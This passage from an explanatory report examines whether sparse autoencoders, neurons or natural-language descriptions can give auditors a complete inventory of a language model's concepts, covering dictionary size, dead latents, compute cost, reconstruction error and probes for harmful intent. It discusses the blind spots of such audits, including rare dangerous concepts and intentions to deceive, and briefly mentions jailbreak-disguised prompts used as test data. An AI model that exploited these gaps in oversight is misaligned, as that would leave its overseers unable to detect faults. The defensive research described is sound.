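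An auditor who read the 2,304 pieces instead of the 49,152 latents would miss a lot of information, because the pieces explained only 55 percent of the variance in the latents' directions. A model may also represent facts about Einstein that don't follow from his being a famous German scientist. The experiment gives good evidence that many latents have recognisable parts, but weaker evidence that the parts could replace them.

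Leask and colleagues conclude that no single dictionary size gives a canonical set, and recommend choosing the size to suit the task. They studied only two fairly small models and no very large dictionaries, but the San Francisco latents show that splitting, at least, continues in a much larger model and dictionaries of up to 34 million latents.

### Concepts that form a curve

A dictionary also has trouble with concepts that don't lie along a single direction. The days of the week, for example, are arranged roughly in a circle, with Sunday next to Monday. Researchers call a curved shape like this, with only a few dimensions, a manifold. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) found manifolds for days, temperatures, ages and colours in Llama 3.1 8B. When they moved activations gradually from one value to another, such as from Wednesday to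 Thursday, the model's predictions changed smoothly. This suggests that the model uses the shape in its computation.

Ideally, a few latents would span the space that contains a manifold, and the same few would be active for every value on it. Bhalla and colleagues call this capture. Shattering is the opposite extreme, where each latent covers its own stretch of the manifold and is inactive elsewhere. Dilution falls between the two, with many latents overlapping and no small group accounting for the whole manifold.

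They trained five types of sparse autoencoder on one layer of the model and analysed those that explained more than 85 percent of the variance. On average, the dictionaries diluted the manifolds, using many more latents for each one than it had dimensions. On the manifold for years, most types of autoencoder learned some latents for the last digit and others for the decade. A reviewer looking at a last-digit latent would see it respond to 1947, 1957 and 1967, and could easily miss that it was part of how the model represents time.

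Entries for days of the week also multiply in a larger dictionary. Discussing their stitching results, Bussmann and Leask reported that the dictionary with 768 latents had one latent for weekdays, while the dictionary with 49,152 had latents for individual days and others that each covered several days. The larger dictionary therefore has more than seven entries for what may be a single circular feature.

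How far this can go is the subject of a mathematical model by Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*. They treat training as a matter of dividing N latents among the model's features so as to make the following sum as small as possible:

Σ pᵢ Lᵢ(nᵢ)

Here pᵢ is how often feature i occurs, nᵢ is the number of latents it receives, and Lᵢ is the loss that remains on that feature. For a feature with one direction, the first latent removes all the loss that any latent can. It is then best to give each feature one latent, starting with the most common, so N latents represent N features. But on a manifold, additional latents can each cover a shorter stretch and reduce the loss a little more. If the manifold is common enough, adding a latent there can reduce the total loss more than adding the first latent for a rare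 concept.

Suppose that the frequency of features falls with their rank i as i^−(1+α), and that the loss on each feature falls as n^−β, where n is the number of latents assigned to it. If β is smaller than α, adding latents to common features reduces the loss so much that the number of features found grows only as N^((1+β)/(1+α)), where N is the total number of latents. With α = 0.5 and β = 0.25, for instance, the exponent is 0.83, so a dictionary one hundred times larger finds only about 46 times as many features. In one simulation where only the most common feature was a manifold, a dictionary of 100 million latents found just 3 million features because the other 97 million latents all went to the manifold.

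Michaud and colleagues leave open whether real dictionaries behave this way. When they trained small autoencoders on points on a circle, dozens of latents could each reduce the loss further. When they let the distance from the centre vary too, as it would if a concept varied in strength, adding latents soon stopped helping. Bhalla and colleagues found that real dictionaries do use redundant latents on manifolds, though far fewer than the worst case in the simulation would require. Auditors therefore can't treat the number of latents as a count of concepts, and they don't know how much to correct it.

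Counting groups of latents instead of single latents might give a more accurate number of concepts. Bhalla and colleagues grouped latents that were active together more or less often than their individual frequencies would predict. This recovered known manifolds for temperature, colour and political bias, and revealed another for uncertainty in scientific measurements. Grouping latents by the similarity of their directions didn't work, because latents for different parts of a curve can point in very different directions. Bhalla and colleagues still consider their method a workaround, since latents that respond to several things make the groups less distinct. A reviewer would also need more time to check a group than a single latent.

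Manifolds may also explain why dictionaries aren't unique. Bhalla and colleagues point out that many arrangements of latents can cover the same curve equally well, so two training runs can produce different lists from the same model.

### The return to neurons

Neurons are part of the model, so two auditors who use them start from the same list, and neither has to train a dictionary or worry about what it failed to reconstruct. The list is still long. The *Neuron Persona Library*, a website, lists 442,368 neurons for Qwen3-8B, or 884,736 entries if the positive and negative sides count separately. It records how the model answered "Who are you?" when each neuron was pushed in each direction. Another language model labelled all the answers, and no person has checked the labels.

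The traditional objection to neurons is that they mix unrelated concepts. The best-known example is a neuron in an early image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata, who helped establish this view, now rejects it as a general account. Cammarata estimates that roughly 90 percent of neuron poles in Qwen3-32B have one main job, another 7 percent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent are not yet understood. Some apparent mixtures grew out of one idea. For example, a neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain those letters. Cammarata grants that the percentages depend on how many weak activations one includes and what one counts as "one thing".

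Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, make a similar case by considering what a neuron adds to the residual stream as well as what activates it. A neuron always adds the same vector, multiplied by its activation. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B is active for both the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and John the Evangelist. These inputs seem unrelated, but the neuron adds the name "John" in both cases. It fails the test of responding to coherent inputs, yet it has a single causal role. In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1 percent of the time or less.

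The same neuron shows why a clear meaning may not be enough for an audit. The entry "John" is accurate, but an auditor who wants to know what the model can do with stolen passwords would have no reason to open it. Shone and Dunlap also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although these neurons generally represent related concepts. An inventory of neurons may therefore have no single entry for something the model knows.

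Neurons can still be useful without a complete list. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

There is also some evidence that neurons have few roles. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) sorted the roles that each neuron plays in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B into "modes". Most neurons had only one mode, or one that mattered far more than the rest. Exceptions included a neuron for Colorado with a rare mode for tornadoes. Ignoring a rare mode usually does little harm, but an audit may be meant to find such rare behaviour.

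Tigges and colleagues also switched off the weakest 92.2 percent of neuron activations in the model's experts (its specialised parts), which increased its loss by only 2.9 percent. When inneratom-ai applied the same limit on loss to other models, the largest Gemma 3 model still needed about 286,000 neurons per token, compared with fewer than 300 latents in the Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries. The comparison isn't exact, since each dictionary covered a single layer and didn't have to meet that limit. But even divided among several dozen layers, 286,000 neurons is still thousands per layer. Circuits for particular behaviours can be much smaller, like the 200-neuron circuit for subject-verb agreement.

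The evidence on earlier networks is mixed. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* reports that neurons gave worse explanations of AlexNet, an early image model, than principal components, the directions along which activations vary most. Cammarata attributes the tangled neurons in another early image model partly to its architecture and found that newer designs made neurons much easier to interpret. The AlexNet results may therefore not apply well to current models. The 90 percent figure for language models also needs an independent test, which inneratom-ai is planning.

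Even if every neuron had one clear function, the number of neurons wouldn't settle how many concepts a model has. Cammarata trained versions of an image model across a 300-fold range of sizes. Smaller versions had one neuron for many kinds of car, while larger ones had separate neurons for specific cars. The San Francisco concept split in a similar way, except that here the people who build the model set the level of detail, rather than the people who train the dictionary.

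### Descriptions written on demand

An auditor can avoid choosing a fixed set of units by having a language model describe each activation in words. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduced a way to do this with two modified copies of the model under study. The first copy, the verbalizer, receives a prompt in which the activation replaces one token's vector, and writes a description of the activation. The second, the reconstructor, contains only the layers up to the one the activation came from, and tries to reproduce the activation from the description alone.

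An untrained verbalizer writes nonsense because it has never encountered an activation in that position. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues begin with supervised training. They cut off texts at random points, record the activation at the last token and have Claude Opus 4.5 summarize the text up to that point. The verbalizer learns to produce the summary from the activation, and the reconstructor learns the reverse. They then train the two together. Reinforcement learning rewards the verbalizer for descriptions that lead to accurate reconstructions, while the reconstructor learns to use the descriptions better.

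They measure success by the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Here h is the original activation, ĥ is the reconstruction and h̄ is the average activation. Always guessing the average gives a score of 0, and perfect reconstruction gives 1. If guessing the average gives an error of 0.50 and the reconstruction gives 0.15, the score is 0.7. The first stage of training typically reached 0.3 to 0.4, and the second reached 0.6 to 0.8, which still leaves at least a fifth of the variance unexplained.

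A description could score well without meaning what it appears to mean, because the two copies could develop a private code. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked for one by paraphrasing the descriptions, reordering their points and translating them into French. The scores fell only slightly, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

The researchers also tested whether the descriptions reflect something the model uses. While Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a rhyme about a man who grabs a carrot, the description of its activation suggested that it planned to end with "rabbit". The researchers changed the description to mention a mouse, turned both versions back into activations and added the difference to the model's own activation. A large enough addition changed the rhyme as intended about half the time.

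The descriptions often contain false details, which the researchers call confabulations. For example, one description of a passage about Korean historical records named the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, which the passage didn't mention. Claims about the general theme were right more often than claims about names or quotations, and claims that recurred across neighbouring tokens were also more reliable. Removing a true claim tended to hurt the reconstruction more than removing a false one, but the effect varied too much to be used to check individual claims. The rate of false claims stayed about the same throughout training, even as reconstruction scores improved.

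These tests cover only claims about the text the model was reading, which anyone can check by reading it too. Auditors care more about claims such as that the model suspects a trick or plans to deceive, which are much harder to verify. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using the descriptions to generate hypotheses and then testing those by other means.

The verbalizer can write about any concept it has words for, so there is no fixed list of concepts. The amount of reading depends on how many activations the auditors examine. For a 10,000-token conversation, a 100-word description for each token at a single layer would total a million words, so people would have to read a sample or leave most of the reading to another model. The descriptions can help explain an output or point to a fault, but without a complete list they can't show that the model has no faults.

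## Sizing the dictionary

Auditors who want to give an all-clear still need a fixed list, and have to decide how long to make it. A short dictionary leaves out rare concepts, but a long one takes a lot of compute to train, and many of its latents may never activate.

### Published sizes

In 2024, two companies trained very large dictionaries, each on a single layer of one model. Templeton and colleagues trained three on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, with about 1, 4 and 34 million latents. At OpenAI, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues trained one with 16 million latents on a layer five-sixths of the way through GPT-4 (*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, 2024).

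Later releases have covered more layers without adding latents. In 2025, Ameisen and colleagues spread the 30 million latents of their largest transcoder over all the layers of Claude 3.5 Haiku. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) provides dictionaries for every layer of Google's open Gemma 3 models, and *Qwen-Scope* (2026) covers every layer of seven Qwen models. The table gives the largest size from each source. The totals for Gemma and Qwen add up the residual-stream dictionaries of all layers.

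| Source | Model | Layers | Latents per layer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Templeton and colleagues | Claude 3 Sonnet | 1 | 34 million | 34 million |
| Gao and colleagues | GPT-4 | 1 | 16 million | 16 million |
| Ameisen and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Haiku | all | varies | 30 million |
| McDougall and colleagues | Gemma 3 27B | all 62 | 262,000 | 16 million |
| *Qwen-Scope* | Qwen3-30B-A3B | all 48 | 131,000 | 6 million |

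McDougall and colleagues also trained wider dictionaries, with about a million latents each, but only for four layers of each model. Their release includes separate dictionaries for each layer's attention and MLP outputs, which would bring the Gemma total to 49 million. But these totals count many concepts more than once. When the researchers combined latents from several layers into one dictionary, they had to filter out duplicates because latents from different layers often stood for roughly the same concept.

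Dictionaries stopped growing partly because researchers turned to other tools. Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* says the team has given lower priority to fundamental research on sparse autoencoders. In November 2026, Neuronpedia, a website where researchers browse the insides of models, announced on its blog, *The Residual Stream*, that it had added 8.6 million neurons from nine models.

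### Dead latents

The largest Claude dictionary had 34 million latents, but about 65 percent of them were dead. Templeton and colleagues counted a latent as dead if it didn't activate once in a sample of 10 million tokens. The dead share was 2 percent in the smallest dictionary and 35 percent in the middle one. Making the dictionary eight times larger, from 4 to 34 million latents, therefore raised the number of live latents only from 2.7 million to about 12 million.

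A latent can die during training if its weights shift so that no token activates it. Its output is then always zero, so small changes to its weights don't affect the loss. Training adjusts weights according to how changing them affects the loss, so it stops adjusting these and the latent stays off.

Gao and colleagues found that up to 90 percent of latents could die without intervention. They made two changes to prevent this. Each latent starts with the same direction in the encoder and the decoder, so that from the beginning it responds to the pattern it adds to the reconstruction. They also added a loss term that uses dead latents to reconstruct what the other latents missed, which lets training adjust the dead ones again. Only 7 percent of the latents in their largest dictionary were dead. That left about 15.6 million live latents, more than in the Claude dictionary with twice as many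 entries.

The test for dead latents becomes unreliable for very long dictionaries. Suppose a latent responds perfectly to a concept that appears once in a billion tokens. A sample of 10 million tokens has a 99 percent chance of not containing the concept, in which case the test would class the latent as dead. An auditor who deleted dead latents to shorten the list could delete the entries for the rarest concepts, which may include the dangerous ones.

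### How rare a concept can be

The number of alive latents also determines roughly how rare a concept can be and still have its own latent. Templeton and colleagues studied this with 100 to 200 names each of chemical elements, cities, animals and foods. They gave Claude 3 Sonnet a short prompt ending in each name and took the five latents most active on the last token. The model wrote an explanation of each latent, and a person judged whether the explanation singled out the concept. The researchers then compared the results with how often each name appeared in text similar to the dictionary's training data.

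Common names almost always had a latent and very rare ones didn't. In all three dictionaries, the chance of having one passed 50 percent at a frequency slightly below one divided by the number of alive latents. When the researchers multiplied each frequency by the number of alive latents, the curves for the three dictionaries nearly coincided. If A is the number of alive latents and f is the frequency at which a concept has an even chance of its own latent, then

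f ≈ 1/A

The largest dictionary has 12 million alive latents (A), so a concept has an even chance of getting its own latent if it appears about once in 12 million tokens, or roughly once in a hundred novels. For a concept that appears once in a billion tokens to have the same chance, the dictionary would need about a billion alive latents, 83 times as many. If 65 percent of the latents died, it would need 2.9 billion in total.

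This fits the account by Michaud and colleagues, in which training gives latents to the most common features first. If a concept's frequency is proportional to 1/r, where r is its frequency rank, a dictionary with ten times as many latents reaches concepts ten times rarer. That explains why the threshold frequency is inversely proportional to A, but not why their product is so close to 1.

The rule is less certain for the concepts that matter most in an audit. Templeton and colleagues chose concepts that a single word can identify, so they could count them by searching for that word. No single word identifies an intention to deceive, so its frequency is hard to measure. No one has checked the rule at a billion latents, either. A concept without its own latent may also still be present in the dictionary as a combination of latents, where a reviewer reading the entries one at a time would miss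 it. For example, Templeton and colleagues note that latents for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together identify New York City.

Auditors may be able to get a rare concept into a smaller dictionary by changing the dictionary's training text. Suppose a concept appears once in a billion tokens of ordinary text but once in 10,000 tokens of a specialised collection. If that collection makes up 1 percent of the training text, the concept appears about once in a million tokens, and a dictionary with a million alive latents has an even chance of including it. But Templeton and colleagues couldn't tell whether a concept's frequency matters in the dictionary's training text or in the model's, since the two were very similar. Auditors can also only collect text about dangers they have already thought of.

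### What more latents buy

Frequency determines which concepts get an entry, while scaling laws describe how well the whole dictionary rebuilds the model's activations. Gao and colleagues trained their autoencoders with a rule called TopK, which keeps the k most active latents on each token and sets the rest to zero. Their measure of error is one minus the fraction of variance explained, so 0 is a perfect reconstruction. For n latents in total, the error L on GPT-4 followed

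L(n, k) = exp(α + βₖ ln k + βₙ ln n + γ ln k ln n) + exp(ζ + η ln k)

with α = −0.50, βₖ = 0.26, βₙ = −0.017, γ = −0.042, ζ = −1.32 and η = −0.085. The first term shrinks as the dictionary grows. The second doesn't depend on n, so it is a floor that a longer dictionary can't get below. With k = 32, the formula becomes

L ≈ 1.49 n^−0.163 + 0.199

| Latents | Error that more latents can remove | Floor | Total error |
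|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 0.157 | 0.199 | 0.356 |
| 16 million | 0.100 | 0.199 | 0.299 |
| 1 billion | 0.051 | 0.199 | 0.250 |

The last row extrapolates to a dictionary 60 times longer than any that Gao and colleagues trained. Even if the extrapolation holds, using a billion latents instead of 16 million would reduce the error by only 0.05. Halving the removable part of the error takes about 71 times as many latents. Getting within 0.01 of the floor would take about 24 trillion latents, so lengthening the dictionary won't be enough to get that close.

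Allowing more latents to be active at once reduces the error more than adding latents does. With k = 128, the formula gives an error of 0.231 for 16 million latents, which is lower than for a billion latents with k = 32. The inventory stays the same length, but an explanation of any one token may then involve four times as many entries as with k = 32. As k approaches the number of dimensions in the activation, however, reconstruction becomes trivial, even if the latents don't represent anything in particular.

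Gao and colleagues' law came from one layer, and other layers behave differently. *The Geometric Wall* (Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues, 2026) fitted similar laws to 844 sparse autoencoders covering all 68 layers of two Gemma 2 models. Outside the earliest layers, extra latents reduced the error fastest about five-sixths of the way through the model, and more slowly in the middle. Gao and colleagues trained their autoencoders about five-sixths of the way through, so their law may be optimistic for the middle layers, where Templeton and colleagues worked. Most of the Gemma layers had dictionaries of only two sizes, too few to separate the error floor from the rate of improvement.

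To find out why layers differ, Zaher and colleagues trained small autoencoders on 150 artificial manifolds. The error fell more slowly with dictionary size on manifolds with more dimensions. Curvature mainly affected the error left at the largest size. This suggests that the error floor comes at least partly from curved concepts, which a few straight directions can't fully reproduce.

*Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data* (Koriagin, Balagansky and Gavrilov, 2026) also finds an error floor, in a smaller model. It fits a scaling law to one layer of Llama 3.1 8B with k = 32. The law levels off when the dictionary explains 76 percent of the variance, leaving an error of 0.24. The largest dictionary tested had only 128,000 latents and explained 72 percent, so this floor is also an extrapolation.

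A larger dictionary sometimes performs worse. In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) replaced activations in Qwen3-1.7B with their reconstructions and measured how much of the model's performance remained. For the outputs of attention layers, dictionaries with 65,000 latents gave less stable results than those with 16,000 at the same sparsity. The researchers suspect that feature splitting broke stable concepts into less consistent pieces.

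### Why larger models need longer dictionaries

Gao and colleagues compared models of different sizes from the GPT-4 family, keeping k at 32. Larger models needed more latents than smaller ones to reach the same error, and gained less from each increase in dictionary size. Koriagin and colleagues' results on Qwen3 models fit this pattern. Dictionaries with 32,000 latents explained at most 79.6 percent of the variance in the 1.7-billion-parameter model and 74.3 percent in the 8-billion-parameter model.

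An auditor who keeps the same dictionary size when a developer releases a larger model should expect a less faithful inventory. One likely reason is that larger models contain more knowledge and represent finer distinctions, so there are more concepts to list. Another is that their activations are wider. An activation has 2,048 numbers in the smaller Qwen3 model and 4,096 in the larger, but the dictionary has to describe either one with 32 latents.

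### How many features there might be

Nobody knows how many features a large model has. Templeton and colleagues say they have no estimate and don't know how they would recognise a complete set, but they think it quite likely that the full set is orders of magnitude larger than what they found. If it were two orders of magnitude larger than their 12 million alive latents, it would contain 1.2 billion features.

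The width of the model hardly limits the size of the dictionary. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) shows mathematically that the number of features a model can store and read out can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions, provided that few are active at once. A standard argument about random directions shows that d dimensions can hold at least about exp(dε²/4) directions if no two overlap by more than ε. With 8,192 dimensions and overlaps of up to 0.1, that is about 780 million directions. Allowing overlaps of up to 0.2 raises the number to about 4 × 10³⁵, far more features than any model could learn from its training text.

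Other estimates start from what a model could have learned. The following rough calculations are for an imaginary model with 70 billion parameters and 8,192 dimensions, trained on 15 trillion tokens.

| Starting point | Assumption | Features |
|---|---|---|
| Number of weights | Each feature takes up 8,192 weights, enough to specify one direction | 8.5 million |
| Width | The number of features equals the square of the width | 67 million |
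| Memory | The model stores 6 billion bits of facts, at 12 bits per feature | 500 million |
| Rarity | The model learns any concept it has met 1,000 times, and the frequency rule holds | 15 billion |

The highest estimate is nearly 1,800 times the lowest. The first estimate assumes that features don't share weights, although superposition would let them. The third depends heavily on how many facts one feature can hold. The last uses a rule that researchers have measured in real dictionaries, but it extends that rule more than a thousandfold and relies on a guess about how many examples a model needs. It also counts the latents a dictionary would need to list each concept separately, even if the model builds some concepts from parts.

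Feature splitting makes the question even harder, because the count depends on how finely one divides concepts. Even the lowest figure is a problem for planning an audit, since reviewers who can read 3,000 entries would cover only about one in every 2,800 entries.

### The cost of a full dictionary

The compute needed for training depends on the number of latents multiplied by the number of tokens. Templeton and colleagues point out that if each concept has to appear a fixed number of times in training, the number of tokens must grow in proportion to the number of latents. A dictionary with ten times as many latents would then take a hundred times as much compute to train.

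Koriagin and colleagues measured how much varied data a dictionary needs. They kept the total amount of training fixed but changed how many distinct activations it used, repeating them to make up the difference. Quality rose with the number of distinct activations, then levelled off. At their largest training budget, this happened at 20 to 40 million distinct activations for a dictionary of 16,000 latents and at 160 to 320 million for one of 128,000, which is roughly 1,200 to 2,400 per latent in both cases.

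Reusing activations saves a lot of storage, but it can miss rare concepts. If a concept appears once in a billion tokens, a set of 320 million independently chosen tokens has a 73 percent chance of not containing it, and reusing the set can't add it. The researchers' main measure of quality is an average over all tokens, which would hardly change if the concept were missing.

The amount of training data a very long dictionary needs is uncertain. Gao and colleagues used 40 billion tokens for 16 million latents, or about 2,400 per latent. But they found that the tokens needed for training to settle grew only as n^0.65, where n is the number of latents. On that trend, a dictionary 60 times longer would need only 14 times as many tokens. They expect the trend to break eventually, because each latent would otherwise receive almost no training.

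Suppose a developer wants a billion latents for one layer of the imaginary 70-billion-parameter model. The encoder and decoder together would have 16 trillion weights, more than 200 times as many as the model itself. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six arithmetic operations per weight for each token. Training the dictionary on 2,400 tokens per latent would therefore take about 2.4 × 10²⁶ operations, 37 times as many as training the model. If the tokens grew only as n^0.65, it would still take about nine times as many as training the model.

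Ameisen and colleagues estimated the computing time for much smaller projects, and the same rule reproduces their estimates to within about 6 percent. A cross-layer transcoder with 2 million latents for Gemma 2 2B, trained on a billion tokens, would take about 210 hours on one Nvidia H100 chip. One with 5 million latents for Gemma 2 9B, trained on 3 billion tokens, would take about 3,800 hours. At the same efficiency, the billion-latent dictionary would need about 130 million chip-hours, or a year and a half on 10,000 chips.

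All of this is for a single layer. Separate dictionaries for 80 layers would take 80 times as much computation, and joint ones can take more. According to McDougall and colleagues, the computation needed for a dictionary that spans layers grows with the square of the number of layers if it includes every connection. They reduced this to roughly linear growth by skipping inactive latents. Templeton and colleagues conclude that finding all the features in every layer with their method would take much more computing power than training the model, and that the field needs far more efficient algorithms.

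Storage is a smaller obstacle. At two bytes per number, 2.4 trillion activations from one layer would fill about 39 petabytes (39 million gigabytes), and Google DeepMind (2025) stored about 110 petabytes while producing Gemma Scope 2. Collecting that many activations would take a long time. Goodfire's *interpretability infra at frontier scale* describes gathering 3 billion activations in one night from Kimi K2 Thinking, a trillion-parameter model. By Koriagin and colleagues' measurements, one night's activations are enough for one or two million latents, and a billion latents would need about 800 such nights.

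Two changes could reduce the compute needed for training. Ameisen and colleagues note that most of the calculations could skip inactive latents. Only the step that finds the active latents has to go through the whole dictionary, and it makes up about a sixth of the work. Training the billion-latent dictionary would then take about six times as much compute as training the model, instead of 37 times. Templeton and colleagues suggest splitting the dictionary into groups and searching only those likely to matter for each token. If each token needed only one group in 64, the compute would fall further, to about a tenth of that used to train the model, but a latent in the wrong group would never activate on the text it was meant to detect.

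## Measuring what the dictionary leaves out

No published dictionary has close to a billion latents, so auditors have to estimate what a smaller one lacks. They can measure how well the dictionary rebuilds the model's activations, how well the model runs on the rebuilt activations, how many known concepts have a latent, or how well the latents detect a chosen concept. The same dictionary can look much better on one of these measures than on another.

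### Variance explained

The dictionaries that Templeton and colleagues trained for Claude 3 Sonnet explained at least 65 percent of the variance in the model's activations. Variance gives most weight to concepts that are common and produce large activations, so this figure isn't the share of the model's concepts that the dictionaries contained. Suppose a concept appears once in a million tokens and accounts for 5 percent of the variance on those tokens. A dictionary missing 10,000 such concepts would explain only 0.05 percentage points less of the variance.

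Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and judged its progress largely by reconstruction scores. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), the team calls this a mistake. Perfect reconstruction would be very useful but seems unrealistic, and nobody knows how to tell from a smaller error what a dictionary can do.

### Running the model on the reconstruction

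A more direct test is to replace the original activation with the reconstruction and run the model's remaining layers. If the dictionary has lost something the model uses, the model will predict the next token less accurately and its loss will rise.

Gao and colleagues ran this test on GPT-4 with their 16-million-latent dictionary. The dictionary scored 98.2 percent on a common measure of fidelity, but GPT-4 with the reconstruction in place predicted text only about as well as a model trained with 10 percent of GPT-4's compute.

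The fidelity score compares the reconstruction with an activation made up entirely of zeros:

fidelity = (loss with zeros − loss with reconstruction) / (loss with zeros − loss of the full model)

Invented numbers show how both results can be right. Suppose the loss is 2 for the full model, 12 with zeros and 2.18 with the reconstruction. Fidelity is then 9.82/10, or 98.2 percent. But a language model's loss falls slowly as training compute grows, so a model trained with a tenth of the compute could have a loss only 9 percent higher, which is also 2.18.

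The fidelity score is so high because the baseline is so poor. Setting the activation to zero throws away everything the earlier layers have computed, including which token the model is reading, and almost any reconstruction does better than that. With the same invented losses, stricter baselines give lower scores:

| Baseline | Loss of the baseline | Score of the dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| Activation set to zero | 12 | 98.2% |
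| Guesses based only on how common each token is | 7 | 96.4% |
| A much smaller language model | 3 | 82% |

Gao and colleagues consider the comparison with compute more natural because it doesn't depend on an arbitrary baseline. By this measure, the substitution lowers GPT-4's accuracy by as much as the other 90 percent of its training compute had raised it. This doesn't mean that the dictionary captures only 10 percent of the model.

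Both figures are averages over ordinary text, so neither would reveal that a rare concept was missing from the dictionary. If omitting a concept raised the loss by 5 on the one token in a million where it matters, the average loss would rise by 0.000005.

### The London boroughs

Auditors can find missing concepts by taking a set of concepts that the model clearly has and looking for each one in the dictionary. Templeton and colleagues tried this with the boroughs of London. Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the boroughs and name dozens of streets in many of them.

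A person followed the same procedure that led to the frequency rule, judging whether the model's explanations of the five most active latents singled out the concept. This required some fine distinctions. For Richard Feynman, the explanation "mid-20th century physicists such as Richard Feynman" didn't count, but the same phrase with "especially" in place of "such as" just barely did.

Even the dictionary with 34 million latents had latents for only about 60 percent of London's 32 boroughs, so around 13 were missing. The true number missing may be a little lower, since the test would not count a latent that ranked sixth or had a vague explanation. But people write about London a great deal, and by the frequency rule a dictionary should contain an even smaller share of rarer concepts. Auditors can run this test only on concepts they think of, which limits its use for finding unknown dangers.

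Some of the missing boroughs may still be present as combinations of latents, like New York City in the earlier example. Latents for south-west London, the Thames and large parks might together pick out the borough of Richmond. That would be enough for an accurate reconstruction, but a reviewer who saw those entries separately would have no reason to think of Richmond. It isn't practical for reviewers to read the combinations either, because the 12 million live latents in this dictionary form about 72 trillion pairs.

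### Probes for a chosen concept

Auditors can use a probe, a simple classifier that detects one concept from a model's activations, to check whether a concept is present in combination. A linear probe learns a weight for each number in the activation from labelled examples, then multiplies each number by its weight and adds up the results. The same method works on a dictionary's latents or reconstructions.

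Gao and colleagues used the simplest version, with one latent per probe. They collected 61 labelled datasets for concepts such as sentiment or the language of a text, and found the latent that best predicted each label. In their tests on GPT-2, larger dictionaries generally did better. The method takes little compute, but its results were noisy, and Gao and colleagues acknowledge that it relies on strong assumptions about which concepts a model would naturally have.

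In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a harder test. To detect harmful intent in requests to Gemma 2 9B, they compared linear probes on the model's activations with probes on a dictionary's latents. They disguised some harmful requests with jailbreaks, texts designed to get around a model's safeguards. They also made some alarming requests harmless, for example by asking only how many words the text contained. They trained the probes on about 4,000 examples and tested them on 3,850 others from different datasets, with new jailbreaks and new harmless variations.

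Smith and colleagues expected the latents to do better on these new prompts, because a probe that uses only a few meaningful latents should have less opportunity to pick up accidental patterns in the training data. But even on the new prompts, the ordinary linear probe ranked a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one more than 99.9% of the time. No single latent could properly separate even the training examples. Probes with about 20 latents could, but they did noticeably worse on the new prompts. Training the dictionary further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

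Another of their experiments tested coverage more directly. They trained a linear probe on the dictionary's reconstructions, so it could draw on any number of latents at once. It did almost as well as the probe on the original activations for familiar kinds of prompts, but its score on the new ones was 0.048 lower, or 0.039 lower with the dictionary they had trained further on chats. A drop of 0.048 means the probe ranks about one pair in 20 wrongly, instead of fewer than one in 1,000. This suggests that the dictionary had lost some information about harmful intent altogether, so combining latents couldn't fully make up for the missing entry.

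The reason small groups of latents did badly is less clear. Smith and colleagues suggest that harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts in the model, or that the dictionary may lack some of those concepts. The latents may also represent accidental patterns just as well as real signs of harm, in which case a probe is no more likely to use the real signs than the accidental patterns.

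The latents did help with cleaning the data. One latent separated harmful from harmless requests very well because it responded to question marks, and only the harmless set contained questions. The researchers removed such differences before making their comparison, which probably helped the linear probes too.

Other studies found much the same. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) compared the two kinds of probe on many datasets and under several difficult conditions. In every condition, probes on latents did worse on average than ordinary logistic regression. Simple methods were also about as good as latents at finding faults in data. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a summary of the same research, adds that reconstruction error may be a poor guide to how well a dictionary performs on practical tasks. Smith and colleagues mention an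 exception, a study of biology-related misuse in which latents had a slight advantage.

These results support using probes for known dangers, but probes can't replace an inventory, because someone has to identify a danger and collect examples of it before training a probe. Probes also give auditors an easy way to check coverage. If a probe works on the original activations but not on the dictionary's reconstructions, the dictionary has probably lost something the model represents.

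### The unexplained residual

The reconstruction error contains whatever a dictionary fails to rebuild, which can include what an auditor is looking for. When Claude 3.5 Haiku refused a scrambled request for password-stealing software, the attribution graph consisted almost entirely of these errors at the words that mattered.

To find out what the error consists of, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, tried to predict it from the activation itself. They split each activation x into three parts:

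x = x̂ + Bx + r

Here x̂ is the dictionary's reconstruction, and B is a fixed matrix chosen so that Bx predicts the error x − x̂ as closely as possible. Bx is the linear part of the error, and the remainder r is the nonlinear part.

The earlier example with legal text, French and negation shows why a missing feature produces linear error. Suppose the dictionary has no latent for French but rebuilds everything else perfectly. Its error is (0, 0.2, 0) on the activation (3, 0.2, 2) and (0, 4, 0) on a French text with activation (0, 4, 1). A matrix that keeps the second number and sets the others to zero predicts both errors exactly from the activations. Nonlinear error needs a different explanation, such as latents that switch on at the wrong point or concepts that form a curve.

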